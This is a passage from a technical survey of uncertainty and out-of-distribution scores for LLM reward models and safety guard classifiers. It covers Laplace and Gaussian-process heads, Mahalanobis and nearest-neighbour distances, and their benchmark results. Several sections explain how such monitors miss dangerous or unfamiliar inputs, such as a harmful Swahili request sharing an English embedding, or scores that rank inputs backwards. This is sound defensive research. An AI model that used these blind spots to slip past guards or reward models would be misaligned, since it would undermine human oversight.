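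This method takes little compute. After one pass through the training data, a developer can invert $M$ once, and the computation per response is again on the order of $d^2$ operations for an embedding of length $d$. With $d = 4096$, the inverse takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per number. The main practical obstacle is access to the training data. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people who use someone else's reward model often don't have the comparisons needed to build $M$.

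### The same width as a Bayesian standard deviation

Bayesian linear regression, which treats the head's weights as random, also gives the confidence width. Suppose that before we see any data, each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$, and that annotators give each response a numerical rating with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After we see the data, the weights have covariance $\sigma^2 M^{-1}$, and the score at $h$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h}$. This is the confidence width with $\sigma$ in place of $\beta$.

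Classifiers learn from labels and comparisons instead of numerical ratings, and then the exact distribution of the weights has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a spread that matches the curvature of the training objective there. In a last-layer Laplace approximation, only the head's weights are uncertain. For a guard model with two labels, the covariance is

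$$\Sigma = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\, h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained guard gives to "unsafe" for training conversation $i$.

Each training embedding now has a weight of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 when the guard's probability is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 99%. A confidently fitted example adds little precision because the sigmoid is almost flat there, so moderate changes to the head would fit the example about as well. If the guard fitted all 99 embeddings at $(1, 0)$ with 99% confidence, the standard deviation there would be 0.71, compared with 1 in the direction with no training data. Familiar data would look nearly as uncertain as unfamiliar data. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.001 restores the contrast, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 31.6.

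Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig used this approximation to address the overconfidence that Hein had earlier helped to prove. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), they average the predictions of all plausible heads, which is approximately the same as dividing the trained score by a number that grows with its variance:

$$z = \frac{\hat w^\top h}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, h^\top \Sigma h}}$$

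For example, a head with weights $\hat w = (1, 0)$ and a covariance with 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal gives an embedding at $(2, 0)$ a confidence of 0.88. At $(2, 50)$, the confidence falls to 0.52, whereas a head that ignored the covariance would still give 0.88. Temperature scaling can't produce this difference, because it divides every score by the same number.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with two labels, treating only the head as uncertain is enough to keep confidence below a fixed limit as an input grows without bound. The limit can still be very close to 1. In the example, confidence approaches about 0.9999999 as the embedding moves farther along the familiar first axis. A wider prior on the weights lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. For LLM classifiers, the formula matters more than the limit because their embeddings are bounded.

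The method needs no retraining, so it is easy to add to an existing reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a head of about 512 weights on a frozen LLM and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show to human annotators.

### Uncertainty beneath the head

Some researchers doubt that uncertainty is best measured in the head. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, so the variance also reflects uncertainty about the layers that produce the embedding. The paper cites earlier experiments on choosing the best of several responses, in which ensembles of adapters helped about as much as ensembles of whole models, but ensembles of heads gave limited improvements.

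That result is weaker evidence against the confidence width than it may seem. Linear heads trained on the same fixed embeddings and comparisons, with a penalty on large weights, have a single best solution and should all end up close to it. They would then disagree little even in directions without training data, where the confidence width is large.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) more directly compares two ways of producing a second model and measuring its disagreement with the first: training another model, and drawing new final-layer weights from a Laplace approximation. Disagreement between the separately trained models tracked the robot's failures much better. The Laplace approximation also took about five hours to fit for each version of the 550-million-parameter model. However, it kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so it could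 not represent unfamiliar combinations of individually familiar coordinates. Predicting a robot's movements is also quite different from scoring text.

*RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads and adapters with Bayesian linear heads for reward models. Model size and the choice of starting model affected performance most, and the paper recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This suggests a developer may gain more from a better embedding than from a better formula for the head's uncertainty.

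### Gaussian-process heads

The confidence width can understate uncertainty for short embeddings because a linear score has no uncertainty at the origin. A Gaussian process avoids this by using the similarity between embeddings. It is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby points have similar values. A common choice gives two embeddings the similarity $\exp(-\lVert h - h'\rVert^2/2)$, which is 1 when they coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. Training data reduce uncertainty at similar embeddings and have almost no effect on distant ones.

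With the same 99 training embeddings and $\lambda = 1$, the two methods give these standard deviations, leaving out $\beta$ and treating the labels as numerical ratings:

| Embedding | Linear head | Gaussian-process head |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, as in training | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| $(0, 0.1)$ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| $(10, 0)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The short embedding at $(0, 0.1)$ now gets a high value. But the scale of the embeddings matters a lot. Two embeddings five units apart have a similarity of only 0.000004, so if similar texts were typically that far apart, every new input would look unfamiliar.

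Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, built a Gaussian-process head into a deep network and called the result the spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP). They started from the worst-case argument that, if nothing is known about the labels of inputs outside the training domain, the safest prediction for those inputs is an equal probability for every label. To make that prediction, the classifier has to measure how far an input is from the training data. It therefore needs a head that responds to distances between embeddings, and earlier layers that keep different inputs apart.

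Xu and colleagues adapted SNGP to the preference model they use to decide which pairs of responses to send to a stronger judge. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives each pair one embedding of length 4,096. They trained on 6,766 comparisons.

The first change is spectral normalization, which shrinks a matrix whenever its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector, exceeds a set limit. Each transformer block adds a correction to its input. If every correction changes by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of any change in its input, then after $k$ blocks two inputs stay at least $(1-\alpha)^k$ times their original distance apart. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 11 blocks, the distance could still shrink to 0.0005 of its original value. Xu and colleagues normalize only a linear layer in the last of the model's 32 transformer blocks, with a limit of 1.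 The guarantee therefore doesn't cover their model, and this step doesn't rule out feature collapse in the earlier layers.

The second change replaces the linear head. Exact calculations with a Gaussian process require inverting a matrix with one row for every training example, so SNGP approximates it with $D$ random cosine features:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + a), \qquad g = v^\top \phi(h)$$

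The entries of $W$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $a$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed. The inner product of two embeddings' features approximates their similarity. The estimated difference in quality between the two responses, $g$, is linear in the features, so this is again a Bayesian linear model, with $\phi(h)$ in place of $h$. Xu and colleagues use 4,096 features and train $v$ together with the LLM's weights for two passes through the data.

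They then freeze the weights and make a third pass to compute the covariance:

$$\Sigma = \Big(\tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $\tau = 0.001$ plays the role of $\lambda$, and confidently fitted pairs again count for little. For a new pair, the uncertainty and the final output are

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \eta\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(h)}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}$$

This has the same form as Kristiadi and colleagues' formula. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the longer account of SNGP, gives $\pi/8$, or about 0.39, as the usual value of the scaling factor $\eta$. Xu and colleagues set it to 10, so the same variance reduces confidence much more.

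Since $u$ is never below 1, dividing $g$ by it can't change the sign of $g$. If $g = 2$ and $u = 1.4$, the first response still wins, but its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.81. The uncertainty can make a single verdict less confident or flag it for another judge, but it can't correct it. But an average of several comparisons can change sign. Suppose a response beats one rival by 1.0 with $u = 1.45$ and loses to another by 0.8 with $u = 1.1$. Its average advantage is 0.10 before the division and −0.02 after.

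The model with the Gaussian-process head was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary preference model. It got 87.3% of pairs right on RewardBench, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary model, and 68.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 68.7%.

### How far the approximation can be trusted

Liu and colleagues tested both parts of SNGP on a smaller language model, BERT. They trained it to recognize requests for 150 services and checked whether its uncertainty could be used to detect requests that belonged to none of them. The AUROC for detecting these out-of-scope requests was 0.897 for ordinary BERT, 0.922 with spectral normalization alone, 0.941 with the Gaussian-process head alone and 0.969 with both. The head alone raised the expected calibration error from 0.024 to 0.075, while the full method lowered it to 0.014. So on this task the head worked better when spectral normalization was applied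 to the layers beneath it. The experiment did not measure how well the uncertainty detects wrong verdicts.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. It also notes that networks trained from different starting points can settle on quite different solutions, and that SNGP misses this part of the epistemic uncertainty because it uses only one network.

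The random features can also cause variance starvation, in which a model with a limited number of features systematically underestimates uncertainty away from the data (*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, 2026). An exact Gaussian process can always treat a distant point as new, but 4,096 features provide only 4,096 independent directions. Once the training data cover them all, any new input is a combination of directions already seen. Xu and colleagues have 13,532 training inputs, counting both orders of each pair, which is more than enough to cover them.

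With these settings, a feature vector unlike anything in training would have a variance of about $1/\tau = 1{,}000$ and a $u$ of about 100. On both benchmarks, about 98% of pairs had a $u$ of at most 1.45, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.11, and none exceeded 10, far below the value for a completely unfamiliar input. Average uncertainty was still higher on the benchmarks than on the data from the training source, so $u$ does respond to the change of dataset. We can't tell from these figures whether the benchmarks are fairly close to the training data or the features capture too little of what is new in them.

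### Scores that comparisons do not determine

Xu and colleagues have a more basic objection to measuring the uncertainty of a reward model's score, whether with last-layer embeddings or ensembles. Comparisons leave the score free to shift by any amount $s(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$, which is why they chose a preference model. Even infinitely many comparisons could not determine $s(x)$, so it is unclear what an uncertainty about the score should measure. Numerical ratings of single responses would solve the problem, but good ones are scarcer than comparisons.

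One option is to set the missing amount by convention. *RewardUQ* trains an ensemble of heads with a penalty on the squared sum of the two responses' scores. The penalty is smallest when the scores sum to zero, which pushes the heads toward a common level. That level is arbitrary, but this does no harm if only score differences matter later.

Another is to measure the uncertainty of the difference directly. For two responses to the same prompt with embeddings $h_1$ and $h_2$, the difference in scores is $w^\top(h_1 - h_2)$, and any $s(x)$ cancels. The matching matrix uses differences too:

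$$M_\Delta = \lambda I + \sum_i (h_{i,1} - h_{i,2})(h_{i,1} - h_{i,2})^\top$$

Zhang and colleagues build their matrix from the embeddings of the two responses separately, whereas $M_\Delta$ uses the difference between them, and this choice can reverse the result. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for English responses and 0 for Swahili ones, and the second describes their style. The training data contain 50 comparisons between English responses at $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. With $\lambda = 1$, Zhang and colleagues' matrix has 101 and 26 on its diagonal, while $M_\Delta$ has 1 and 51. If an English response is then compared with a Swahili one in the same style, the difference is $(1, 0)$, and the width is 0.1 with Zhang and colleagues' matrix and 1 with $M_\Delta$. The larger width is right, because no annotator compared responses in different languages and the data therefore contain no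 information about the language weight. Zhang and colleagues' matrix gives a small width only because every training response was in English.

When Zhang and colleagues train a chatbot, they subtract the average embedding of a set of reference responses from the average embedding of the chatbot's responses. This removes whatever the two averages share, but they still measure the result with the original matrix.

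Ono and colleagues use differences without any training data. They ask how far the head's weights would have to move before a response's score crossed the average for its group, where every response in the group answers the same prompt. The answer is

$$\frac{|r_j - \bar r|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where $r_j$ and $h_j$ are the response's score and embedding, and the bars denote group averages. If two responses each score 0.5 above average and lie 2 and 10 units from the average embedding, these distances are 0.25 and 0.05, so the second verdict is more fragile. The prompt's constant cancels here too. But the formula treats every direction as equally uncertain, so it measures how easily a verdict would flip, with no information about which directions the training data covered.

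Using differences therefore resolves the objection, but it can also remove a useful warning. Suppose both responses are in Swahili and one recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals. If a third coordinate, absent from the training data, equals 3 for both, each response alone has a width of at least 3. *RewardUQ* places an interval around each score and takes the largest and smallest differences that the intervals allow, so the two widths add up to at least 6. But the third coordinate is zero in $h_1 - h_2$, so the comparison appears as reliable as one between English responses.

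Whether the comparison should look safe depends on whether the embedding is general enough to leave only the head uncertain. If it is, the unfamiliar coordinate shifts both scores by the same amount and cannot affect which response wins. If the embedding doesn't represent the danger properly in Swahili, the verdict may well be wrong, and the subtraction has removed the evidence that the input was unfamiliar. The joint embedding of Xu and colleagues avoids the subtraction, so an unfamiliar language can still raise $u$, while the prompt's constant never enters. It needs more computation because the model has to read every ordered pair. Four responses to one prompt take 12 passes through the LLM, compared with four for a reward model.

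## Measuring distance from the training embeddings: Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

Confidence widths and Gaussian-process heads measure the head's uncertainty at a given embedding. Other scores instead measure how far the embedding is from the training embeddings. These scores also assume that the classifier gives unfamiliar inputs unusual embeddings. They need no retraining, only the training embeddings and, for some versions, the training labels.

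### Distance in units of spread

Plain (Euclidean) distance treats every direction alike, but embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance scales each deviation by the usual variation in its direction. If $\mu$ is the mean of the training embeddings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

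Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose the mean is $(2, 0)$ and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The embedding $(6, 0)$ is four units from the mean, or two standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The embedding $(2, 2)$ is two units from the mean, but that is four standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4. The second embedding is therefore more unusual, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller.

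The Mahalanobis distance $d$ is nearly equivalent to the confidence width. If we append a 1 to every embedding to represent the head's constant term, and $\lambda$ is negligible, the squared width without the factor $\beta$ is exactly $(1 + d^2)/N$, where $N$ is the number of training embeddings. The two scores therefore rank inputs identically.

The hard part of computing the Mahalanobis score is estimating and inverting the covariance matrix. For embeddings of length 4,096, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries and cannot be inverted unless there are more than 4,096 training embeddings. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes it invertible, but the score then depends on the size of that multiple, just as the confidence width depends on $\lambda$.

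The estimate of the covariance matrix is still poor when there are twice as many training examples as dimensions. With 8,192 normally distributed training embeddings of 4,096 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096 on the training examples and about 8,200 on new examples from the same source. A threshold set on the training examples would therefore flag almost every new input, so developers need to set it on held-out examples from that source.

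Even with a perfect estimate, a typical familiar embedding would be about 64 from the mean, because each of the 4,096 dimensions adds about 1 to the squared distance. Distances of 50 to 100, like those in Feng and colleagues' experiments, are therefore not alarming in themselves.

### One mean per class

A single mean is a poor summary if the training embeddings form separate groups. Suppose a guard model's embeddings of safe conversations cluster around $(-3, 0)$ and an equal number of embeddings of unsafe ones cluster around $(3, 0)$, each cluster with a variance of 1 in each direction. The overall mean is $(0, 0)$, so an embedding there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though almost no training embeddings are nearby.

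The usual remedy is to compute a mean $\mu_k$ for each label $k$ and take the distance to the nearest one. The classes share one covariance matrix, computed from each embedding's deviation from its own class mean. The embedding at $(0, 0)$ then has a distance of 3. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that works this way, with one mean for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs. It flags an input as OOD if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold. Reward models learn from comparisons, which don't sort responses into classes, so the single mean is the natural choice for them.

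### Subtracting a background

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why the distance often fails on near-OOD inputs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on similar photographs from other classes. Only the 120 embedding directions with the most variance separated these photographs from those in the training classes. The remaining directions contributed a large part of the total distance, but their contribution was about the same for both groups, so they mostly added noise.

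Their relative Mahalanobis distance removes this shared part. It subtracts the squared distance $d_0^2$ to a background distribution, which has the mean and covariance of all the training embeddings regardless of class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h) = \min_k d_k^2(h) - d_0^2(h)$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance to the mean of class $k$. In the guard example, the background has mean $(0, 0)$ and variances of 10 and 1.

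| Embedding | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| $(3, 3)$ | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| $(3, 30)$ | 900 | 900.9 | −0.9 |

The first two embeddings are equally far from the nearest class, but their relative distances differ because $(0, 0)$ lies between the classes, while $(3, 3)$ is unusual only in a direction unrelated to the labels. On the photographs, using the relative distance raised the AUROC for detecting new images from 0.75 to 0.81.

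The third embedding is 30 standard deviations from the nearest class mean but gets the same low score as $(3, 3)$, which is a serious drawback. With any two-label classifier, if the background comes from the same training data, the relative distance depends only on one weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. The score therefore ignores every other direction, much as a linear head does. With $K$ labels, the score depends on at most $K-1$ directions, so the method is much better suited to classifiers with many classes than to a guard with two.

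Ren and colleagues also tested the language model BERT on CLINC150, the benchmark of 150 kinds of request that Liu, Lin and colleagues used for SNGP. Without fine-tuning, switching from the plain distance to the relative one raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the two performed almost equally, at 0.979 for the plain distance and 0.976 for the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation.

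### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a normal distribution fully, but embeddings need not be normally distributed. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to an image classifier's embeddings and rejected normality for every class. Their alternative scales each embedding to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding:

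$$r_k(h) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is that neighbour, also scaled to length 1. With $k = 50$, their choice for one dataset, an input looks familiar only if at least 50 training examples are close to it, so a few odd training examples have little influence.

The nearest-neighbour score needs no class labels or covariance matrix, but it has to store and search the training embeddings. At four bytes per number, a million embeddings of length 4,096 take up 16 gigabytes, compared with 67 megabytes for an inverse covariance matrix. *ReMaD* (2026), a method for adapting classifiers to new domains, uses the Mahalanobis distance partly because comparing each input with individual training samples can require a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

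*How Good Are Large Language Models at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) uses an even simpler score, the highest cosine similarity between the input's embedding and any embedding in a set of familiar examples. The squared distance between vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos$, so this gives the same ranking as the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$. Both scores ignore an embedding's length, so in the first example they give $(6, 0)$ the same value as the mean at $(2, 0)$. Ignoring length loses less information in most current LLMs, because they rescale $h$ anyway.

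Ignoring the length of embeddings can even improve detection. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths of many image models' embeddings vary far more than they would under a normal distribution. In such models, long embeddings had high Mahalanobis distances and short ones had low distances, whether or not the image was familiar. Single-colour pictures, which tend to produce short embeddings, therefore often escaped detection. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance improved detection consistently across 44 models.

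Whether the Mahalanobis distance or the nearest-neighbour score works better depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance. Sun and colleagues compared the two on an image classifier with five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of the OOD images and the Mahalanobis distance 38%. The Mahalanobis distance still did better on three of the five datasets. It accepted 9% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 28% for the nearest-neighbour score, but 84% of photographs of places, compared with 48%.

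### From image classifiers to text

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the class-mean version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They justified it with a result from statistics. If each class's embeddings follow a normal distribution and all the classes share a covariance matrix, then the correct class probabilities come from a linear layer followed by a softmax, which is how most classifiers end. Having such a classifier doesn't imply that the embeddings are normally distributed, since other distributions lead to the same kind of classifier. Lee and colleagues also supported the method by showing that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the classifier's own head.

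The best-known results for the Mahalanobis score depend on more than the final layer. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, the final-layer distance detected 54.5% of the house-number images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The full method detected 96.4%, but it also combined distances from earlier layers and slightly altered each image before scoring it.

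Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied Mahalanobis distance to transformers that classify requests to a digital assistant. They fine-tuned the models on some kinds of request and tested whether the distance detected others. With RoBERTa, the AUROC was 0.984 on CLINC150, 0.998 on a second dataset and 0.976 on a third. With BERT on CLINC150 it was 0.973, slightly above the 0.969 reported for SNGP, even though the distance requires no change to the model. Euclidean distance did far worse. Using one overall mean instead of 150 class means made little difference, and performance then fell less when there was less training data.

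Podolskiy and colleagues attribute these results to the geometry of the fine-tuned embeddings. Familiar requests clustered tightly around their class means, so they varied little outside a space of about 150 dimensions. Unfamiliar requests differed from them in the remaining directions, where the Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that the low-variance directions only added noise in their image classifier. This may be why subtracting a background helps with some embeddings and not with others.

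The remaining errors mostly involved requests similar to those in the training data. For example, the training data included requests to send a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one. For a guard model or a reward model, such subtle differences may matter most.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used the Mahalanobis distance to detect harmful requests to a chatbot without having seen any, treating ordinary requests for help as the in-distribution data. These had no natural classes, so the researchers fitted a single mean and devised a simplified relative distance. This is the squared distance minus the squared distance computed with only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so it is high for unusual combinations of individually normal coordinates. If two coordinates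 each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, $(1, 1)$ scores about −0.9 and $(1, -1)$ scores 18.

The AUROC rose with model size, to about 0.85 for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters. The middle layers gave the best results, so this supports distance scores in general more strongly than it supports using the final-layer embedding. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful requests as well raised the AUROC to 0.94. With the same examples, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, slightly more than the largest model reached without them.

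### Near and far inputs in larger language models

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured embedding distances in RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all eight tests where the unfamiliar texts came from a different dataset. Its AUROC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the unfamiliar texts were news items from the same dataset as the familiar ones but in different categories. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.82 on that test.

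Liu, Zhan and colleagues repeated this kind of test on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's embedding from the layer just before the output. For far-OOD inputs, they used film-review sentences or newsgroup posts as the familiar data and texts from other datasets as the unfamiliar data. For near-OOD inputs, they treated half the kinds of banking or travel request in CLINC150 as familiar and the other half as new. The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance.

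| Familiar data | 7B, no fine-tuning | 65B, no fine-tuning | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (far-OOD) | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Newsgroups (far-OOD) | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Banking requests (near-OOD) | 0.896 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Travel requests (near-OOD) | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.980 |

Far-OOD detection was nearly perfect at every model size. Near-OOD detection had respectable AUROCs but looked much worse at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar banking requests, the untuned 7B model also accepted 57% of the new kinds of request, and the 65B model accepted 26%. Fine-tuning also helped, though Liu, Zhan and colleagues trained the model to write the class name, which is closer to a guard that writes its label than to a reward model with an added head.

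They recommend cosine similarity as the best detector overall, although it was only about as good as the Mahalanobis distance with the full set of familiar examples. On the untuned models, the two scores' AUROCs never differed by more than about 0.02. The advantage of cosine similarity is that it needs very little data. With one example per class, every example equals its class mean, so the covariance matrix is zero and the Mahalanobis distance performs no better than chance. Cosine similarity still had AUROCs between 0.905 and 0.991.

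Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute the success of cosine similarity to how spread out LLaMA's embeddings are. The average cosine similarity between two sentences was about 0.5 in LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.999 in RoBERTa, whose embeddings all point in nearly the same direction.

### When distance ranks inputs backwards

These scores do worse than guessing on some near-OOD inputs. For *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on medical exam questions and averaged the last layer's vectors over all the tokens of each input. The Mahalanobis distance almost perfectly detected questions about computer science and law. On questions about clinical knowledge and anatomy from another dataset, its AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.31, and the nearest-neighbour score did slightly worse. The relative distance, with a third medical dataset as background, reached 0.69 and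 0.73. The Mahalanobis distance also barely separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53.

An anatomy question is arguably familiar to a model trained on medical exams, even if it comes from a different dataset. But similarity alone would only lower the AUROC to about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the supposedly unfamiliar questions usually lie closer to the training mean than new questions from the training source do.

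*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows how unfamiliar inputs can score as more typical than familiar ones. A group's average squared distance from the training mean is the squared distance of the group's centre from that mean plus the group's spread around its centre. Suppose familiar embeddings have 100 coordinates with variance 1, so their average squared distance is 100. An unfamiliar group whose centre is 3 units away but whose coordinates have variance 0.8 averages $9 + 80 = 89$, because its smaller spread more than offsets the distance of its centre.

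Saghir found this pattern in a small current model, Qwen3-0.6B, using non-toxic texts as the familiar data and toxic ones as the unfamiliar data. On one hate-speech dataset, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, while a linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled examples of both groups had 0.644. Ironic tweets also looked more typical than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.435. The features summarize changes across the model's layers, so the experiment does not directly test the final-layer embedding, though the arithmetic applies to any Mahalanobis distance. The reversal is also far from universal, since in ten earlier evaluations five AUROCs were clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive.

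Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. One score that Saghir adapted from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.919 for detecting spam, but only 0.530 when the spam was compared with ordinary messages of similar length. The AUROC of Saghir's own distance score rose from 0.828 to 0.848 when length was matched in the same way. Near-perfect results on texts from different datasets need the same check, because text length often differs between datasets.

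Compressing a whole text into one vector can also hide unfamiliar content. If a familiar text has token embeddings $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and an unfamiliar one has $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, both average to $(0, 0)$. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give this example in *AP-OOD* to motivate a detector that learns which tokens to weight. They tested it on a model trained to summarize BBC news. For detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.69 with Mahalanobis distance on averaged embeddings, 0.54 with nearest neighbours and 0.97 with the new detector. A classifier that uses the last token's embedding doesn't average, but it also compresses the whole text into one vector.

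A developer can correct a distance that ranks some group backwards by reversing it for that group, but needs labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs to discover the problem. The main attraction of distance scores is that they don't require such examples.

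## The case that fine-tuned embeddings hide what the model does not know

Confidence widths, Gaussian-process heads and distance scores all rely on the final-layer embedding $h$, so none of them can detect a difference between inputs that $h$ does not capture. Sceptics argue that training a classifier on labels removes many differences from $h$, including those that would mark an input as unfamiliar.

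### When two inputs share an embedding

Let $s$ be any uncertainty score computed from $h$ alone. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$h(x_1) = h(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s(h(x_1)) = s(h(x_2))$$

Suppose a guard model maps a harmless English request and a dangerous Swahili one to the same embedding. The head must then give both the same label, so one label is wrong. If the label is "safe", no uncertainty threshold applied to that embedding can flag the Swahili request without also flagging the English one.

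A more elaborate head cannot distinguish inputs that share the same final-layer embedding. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which responses to compare, trains several small networks on the last-token embedding of a frozen LLM and uses the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. That spread is identical for every input with the same embedding. An error probe that uses only the final layer has the same limit. Separating these inputs requires other information, such as the vectors in earlier layers or a second model with different embeddings.

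### Close but not equal

The argument is conclusive if different texts have the same embedding, but in LLMs they almost never do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design of current LLMs. If the weights start at random values and are trained by gradient descent, different texts have different last-token embeddings with probability 1.

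The proof uses the fact that these networks are real-analytic functions of their weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. The squared distance between two texts' embeddings is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because some choice of weights gives the texts different embeddings. Random initialization avoids a set with no volume, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights onto it. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to optimizers such as Adam and to other smooth training objectives, which should include the usual objective for reward models.

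Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the embeddings of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. The smallest distance between two last-layer embeddings was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 for Phi-4-mini-instruct. They did not test reward models or guards.

But distinct embeddings are not enough for a detector, because embeddings that are close together have similar confidence widths. The widths differ by at most $\beta\lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is $0.01\beta$ when $\lambda = 1$ and the embeddings are 0.01 apart.

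The Mahalanobis distance can magnify a small gap between familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, as it did for Podolskiy and colleagues in directions where familiar requests barely varied. The sceptical argument therefore requires evidence that the two groups overlap, not just that individual pairs are close.

The embeddings of reliable and unreliable judgements can overlap heavily even if no two are identical. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 0.1 apart. The probability that two embeddings are identical is zero, but the best possible detector has an AUROC of only 0.53.

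Rounding can turn near-collisions into exact ones. Von Strauss proved that a disturbance slightly larger than half the smallest gap between embeddings can merge two of them. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, rounding hidden vectors to 8 bits merged none of the sampled texts, while rounding to 4 bits merged a few, mostly in the deeper layers. For the pairs hardest to separate, the distance per differing token also shrank as texts got longer, which is a concern for guard models that read long conversations.

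Nikolaou and colleagues could reconstruct a text exactly from one layer's vectors for all its tokens. Recovering it from the last token's vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. An embedding may therefore identify its text and still give no simple sign that the text is unfamiliar.

### Why training for a label encourages collapse

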